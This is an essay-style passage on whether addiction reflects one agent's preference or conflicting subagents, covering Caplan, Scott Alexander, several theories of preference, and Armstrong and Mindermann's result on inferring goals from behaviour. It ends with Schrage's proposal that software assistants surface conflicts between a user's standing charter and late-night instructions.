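Bryan Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, defends the single-agent answer. Caplan, an economist, builds on the work of Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who held that mental illness is a myth and that psychiatric diagnoses are really moral judgements. In economic terms, constraints limit what people can do, and preferences determine what they want to do. Paralysis is a constraint. Alcoholism, Caplan argues, is only an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods, such as a career or a stable family. The argument runs:

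1. If a change in incentives is enough to change what someone does, they could have acted differently all along.
2. Heavy drinkers would stop if someone held a gun to their head, and many stop for much less. Caplan cites programmes that pay heavy users moderate sums to give up alcohol or drugs.
3. So drinkers are able to stop, and they drink because they prefer to.
4. Their stated wish to stop doesn't show otherwise, because expressing regret is a good way to avoid blame and punishment.

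Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, and Caplan argues that a drinker's stated wish to stop is often cheap talk. Caplan concludes that forcing people into psychiatric treatment might help their families, but that calling it a benefit to the patients is misleading.

### What a threat shows

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has replied to Caplan three times. One of his objections is that Caplan's test also turns many physical illnesses into preferences. In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, he points out that someone with a migraine would go to a loud party if threatened with a gun, so by Caplan's test a migraine is a preference for lying in a dark room and groaning.

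Caplan had already answered a similar objection about the flu in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*. He accepts that physical illness often changes what people want, but says that it also reduces what they can do, such as how much weight they can lift. Alexander (2020) replied in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* that nobody with the flu cares about that, and that they are bothered by feeling too ill to work, which the test counts as a preference.

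The test also requires a clear line between what people won't do and what they can't do. Alexander imagines a runner who usually stops after 5 kilometres. Under threat of death, the runner manages 6 and then 7. When the runner's whole family is threatened too, the runner manages another 100 metres, but nothing gets the runner to 7.2. It would be odd to say that the difficulty was a preference at 7.1 kilometres and became a constraint at 7.2.

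A commenter on one of Caplan's posts at Econlib, an economics website, pointed out that a terrified person might run a mile in eight minutes but could not keep up that pace for 600 miles. Similarly, a drinker who can stay sober at gunpoint may be unable to make the same effort every evening for years. This seems a better objection than the migraine because, even if Caplan's distinction is right, the gun test covers too short a period. Payments for staying sober are better evidence because they can continue for longer, but they show only what people can do while they are being paid.

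### Goals and urges

Alexander (2015), in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, also doubts that drinkers express regret mainly to avoid blame. He describes a man who gives up drinking and goes to Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years. After a very bad day the man drinks heavily, is so ashamed that he attempts suicide, and then returns to his meetings. The meetings and the suicide attempt would be far more than he needed to excuse one night's drinking.

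Caplan replied that "I have a disease" is such a convenient excuse that heavy drinkers can offer it without feeling that they are deceiving anyone. He added that remorse doesn't prove illness, since Judas hanged himself out of guilt and nobody concludes that he was sick. That may be right about illness, but remorse this strong is not just talk. Drinkers' private behavior could test the excuse theory. If their regret is only for show, they shouldn't take difficult or expensive steps to stop when nobody else will find out.

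In the Econlib post, Caplan concedes that many alcoholics would probably press a button that removed their craving. He calls this a preference about preferences. Someone can dislike having a craving and still prefer to drink while they have it.

Alexander accepts the distinction but thinks it matters more than Caplan allows. Alexander calls the preferences that people want to have "goals", and the ones they would rather not have "urges". In Alexander's model, which draws on research into the brains of lampreys, each possible action has a strength, and the person does whatever has the greatest strength at the time. Alexander gives an example of a drinker who tries to stop:

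| What changes | Strength of staying sober | Strength of drinking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 200 | Drinks |
| He takes a drug that reduces craving and joins Alcoholics Anonymous | 120 | 180 | Drinks |
| He sees a therapist, and his boss threatens to fire him | 150 | 180 | Drinks |
| He stakes 20,000 dollars on staying sober and reads Ainslie on self-control | 190 | 180 | Stays sober |
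| A friend dies, and he stops going to meetings | 170 | 200 | Drinks |

Threatening the drinker with a gun would add a very large number to the sober side. In another example, Alexander gives the fear of death a strength of 9,999. The drinker would then stay sober, but we could learn little from that about evenings when nobody is threatening him.

Caplan could accept every row of this table. The drinker always does whatever has the higher number, so on any one evening a single utility function fits his behaviour. Caplan would call the higher number what the drinker wants, while Alexander would call it an urge that has overridden what he wants. We can't tell from the numbers which description is right, because they measure the strength of the drinker's preferences, and the labels "goal" and "urge" depend on how he feels about those preferences.

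### Where the argument assumes one agent

Caplan insists that anyone who does something either wanted to do it or had to. That holds for a single agent, but in a coalition some members may want to do it while others are outvoted.

Suppose Jan spends the rent money he shares with Maria on wine. He would stop if a gunman threatened to shoot them both for it. This shows that the couple could have done without the wine, but not that Maria prefers wine to paying the rent or that her complaints are insincere. A drinker's subagents would all die with the drinker, so a threat of death gives them all a reason to agree to stop. The threat would stop the drinking whether the drinker was one agent or several.

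Caplan therefore assumes a single agent at step 3, when he moves from "the drinker could have stopped" to "the drinker preferred not to". The argument from one body rests on a similar assumption, that whatever the body does is the choice of one agent.

In 2006, Caplan considered models with several selves and wrote that they might fit a moderate drug user who wants to quit, but not an addict whose only wish is to be left alone. Alexander thought this conceded nearly everything, because most people with addictions or mental disorders want to be rid of at least the worst effects. Caplan replied that the remark was not an endorsement. Caplan meant that anyone who explains mental illness by conflict between selves must conclude that people with the most severe symptoms, who show no conflict, are not ill. This objection to one definition of illness doesn't help us decide how many agents there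 are in a drinker who does feel conflict.

Caplan also argued that if several selves mattered much in practice, stickK, a website that offers commitment contracts, would be a giant company. But low demand for such contracts is poor evidence against inner conflict, as the gym experiment showed. A subagent that wanted to drink would also have a reason to oppose signing one.

### Two views of preference, and a third

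Part of the disagreement is about what a preference is. Some economists, including Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who defended what they called "mindless economics" in a 2008 essay, hold that preferences are only patterns of choice.

Thoma defends a similar view. According to Beck, Thoma sees three advantages in it: economists can keep their subject separate from psychology, avoid relying on disputed theories of mental processes, and apply one theory to people who make decisions in very different ways. Beck replies that economists would keep all three advantages if they defined preferences by their causal role.

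If preferences are only patterns of choice, they can't show how many agents a drinker contains, because one agent or several could produce the same pattern. This view also helps Caplan less than it might seem to, because going to meetings, paying for medication and pouring whisky down the sink are choices too. An observer who sticks to choices can report that the drinker pours whisky away in the morning and buys more at night. An observer who adds that he really wants the whisky, and that the rest is an excuse, is making a claim about his mind as well as his choices.

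The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that preferences are mental judgements that rank one option above another, taking into account everything the person considers relevant. A single choice can't settle what someone prefers, because choices also depend on beliefs. Someone who pours a first drink may expect to stop there. The choice then suggests that they prefer one drink to none, but they may still prefer none to the ten they end up having. Hausman also regards the rule that people always choose what they most prefer as an idealisation, which real people can break.

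Francesco Guala, another philosopher, argues that neither view fits what economists do. He takes a preference to be a disposition to choose in certain ways, given certain beliefs, and thinks that different mechanisms can produce the same disposition. This view seems the most useful here because it lets an economist say that the drinker is disposed to drink at night without deciding whether one judgement or a struggle between several produces that disposition.

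### What would be good for the drinker

In *Scott Alexander on human decision-making*, Kling considers someone who wakes up hungover and resolves never to get drunk again, but later wants another drink when with other people. Kling asks whether this person should seek treatment and whether anyone else should push them into it. He finds no simple answer. Economists have proposed several rules for such cases.

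Suppose a drinker chooses a sober evening over an evening with whisky when asked in the morning, and chooses the reverse at night. At either time, he would rather have a cheap bottle than an identical expensive one. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that we should count one option as better for a person only if they never choose the other when both are available. By this rule, the cheap bottle is better than the expensive one, but neither evening is better than the other. The rule treats the drinker like the committee that wouldn't swap pizzas, with his morning self and his night self each holding a veto. It avoids taking sides between them, but it doesn't settle whether he should drink, which is the question he most needs answered.

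Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to ignore choices that rest on a mistake, such as misunderstanding the options. In an earlier model of addiction, they treated drug use as a mistake when a cue, such as a familiar place, triggers it. If we ignore the drinker's evening choices for this reason, the sober evening becomes the better option. But that result depends almost entirely on our decision to call those choices mistakes.

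Many behavioural economists instead try to work out what a person would choose with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. For the drinker, this purified preference would presumably be to stay sober. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that this method treats each person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. They argued that nobody has shown that removing errors of reasoning would leave one stable set of preferences. The drinker could reason perfectly and still want whisky at night but not in the morning. Requiring complete self-control doesn't solve this, because it assumes that the morning preference should control the evening one.

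We also cannot simply trust whichever preference people endorse. Caplan suggests that most gay teenagers would take a pill that made them straight, and asks whether this shows that they are sick. Their wish to change may come from other people's hostility. Alexander admits that distinguishing goals from urges doesn't solve this problem, and adds the example of someone of normal weight who wants to be as thin as a supermodel. That person's hunger is an unwelcome urge, but few doctors would want to remove it.

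We could also weight the drinker's two preferences and add them up, as Harsanyi did for the members of a society, but it is hard to find the weights. If we use the strengths in the first row of Alexander's table, drinking outweighs staying sober by 200 to 100, and we reach Caplan's conclusion again. If we count hours instead, staying sober might outweigh drinking, because the drinker may want to stop for most of the day. For couples, the weights measure bargaining power, and few people would say that Jan's wishes matter more than Maria's because he usually gets his way.

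We don't need weights if every subagent would accept the same change. Alexander thinks many drinkers refuse help because they expect to lose alcohol and get nothing in return, and would gladly accept a healthier way of coping that worked as well. A person who drinks to forget a trauma might welcome such an alternative both in the morning and at night. When no alternative works as well, someone still has to decide which subagent's wishes come first.

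### Three explanations for the same drinking

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the difficulty extends beyond addiction. They ask whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them, given that people often act against their own goals. They model a person as a reward function R, which scores actions, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the policy π, what the person does in each situation, and has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

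At least three such pairs fit a man who drinks every night:

| Goal | How he decides | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| To drink | Always does what serves his goal best | Drinks |
| To stay sober | Always does what serves his goal worst | Drinks |
| None | Drinks whatever his goal is | Drinks |

In the first line, drinking scores 1 and staying sober scores 0, and the planner picks the higher score. In the second, drinking scores −1 and staying sober scores 0, and the planner picks the lower score. In the third, everything scores 0 and the planner ignores the scores.

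The same method works for any behaviour, and the goal in the first pair is then Dewey's universal utility function. Watching the drinker for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the drinker would do in every possible situation, even with a gun to his head.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of the behaviour. Each pair in the table adds only a few short instructions to that description, so all three are about as simple as possible.

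We can't use simplicity to tell even whether the drinker likes or dislikes drinking. If a goal and a way of deciding together fit his behavior, reversing both gives another pair that fits and is about as simple. This holds when we measure simplicity in any programming language that can express such reversals briefly.

Most people would prefer a fourth explanation, in which the man wants to stop and usually plans sensibly but gives in to strong cravings. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that explanations of this kind are more complex than the three in the table, because they have to specify how strong each bias is and when it appears.

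To choose between the pairs, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about which goals people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Caplan assumes that what people do serves their goals, which selects the first pair. Someone else might assume that people usually mean what they say when they are calm, which supports the fourth pair. The second assumption seems more reasonable for the man who spent three years at Alcoholics Anonymous, but neither follows from behaviour alone. People often agree about when others are acting irrationally, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people already share many such assumptions.

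All four explanations give the drinker a single reward function. If we also allow several subagents with different goals and a rule for combining them, more explanations will fit the same behavior.

### Software that takes sides

People increasingly let software assistants shop, book and pay for them, and these assistants need a way to handle conflicting instructions. Suppose the drinker tells his assistant in the morning never to order alcohol, then tells it at 11 at night to order whisky. Obeying the later instruction helps the evening subagent, and refusing it helps the morning one.

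In *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, Schrage, of the MIT Sloan School of Management, argues that assistants side by default with whichever self is giving the instructions. Schrage describes a finance chief who clears 17 of an assistant's recommendations after midnight, mainly to empty the queue. The assistant may obey perfectly and still serve the exhausted self against the self that set the company's priorities.

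Schrage's remedy is a charter, a set of standing instructions about what the assistant should do, what it should question and when it should ask permission. In one example, the finance chief requires the assistant to flag any supplier renewal above a 5 per cent threshold. Late one night, the chief tells it to push one through. The assistant records the conflict and shows it to the user, rather than obeying or refusing. For important decisions, the user must say what has changed since the original rule, such as an assumption or a constraint. The drinker's assistant could do the same with the whisky order, and the arrival of guests might be a good enough reason to go ahead.

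Schrage doesn't think any self has a natural right to rule the others. A charter has authority because the person wrote it after reflection, away from immediate temptation, and was willing to be judged by the results. These conditions favour the morning subagent, so the charter resembles a purified preference and has some of the same weaknesses. A gay teenager could calmly write a charter while under pressure from others. Schrage lets people revise their charters, which reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

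Schrage also hopes to use assistants to measure the selves. For Schrage, a self exists to the extent that it can bind or override the others, so an assistant's record of broken commitments would show which selves a person has. But a single agent who learned something new during the day would leave the same kind of record. Schrage accepts that broken commitments need interpretation, yet also defines the selves by them. The record therefore can't test whether a person is a coalition, because Schrage already assumes so in defining the selves, just as Caplan assumes a single agent.

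Schrage reports no data, but a trial could test whether charters help. Researchers could give some drinkers an assistant that obeys the latest instruction, and others one that reminds them what they asked for that morning before it obeys. If the second group drank less and preferred their assistant both in the morning and at night, the researchers could recommend it without deciding which subagent should win.
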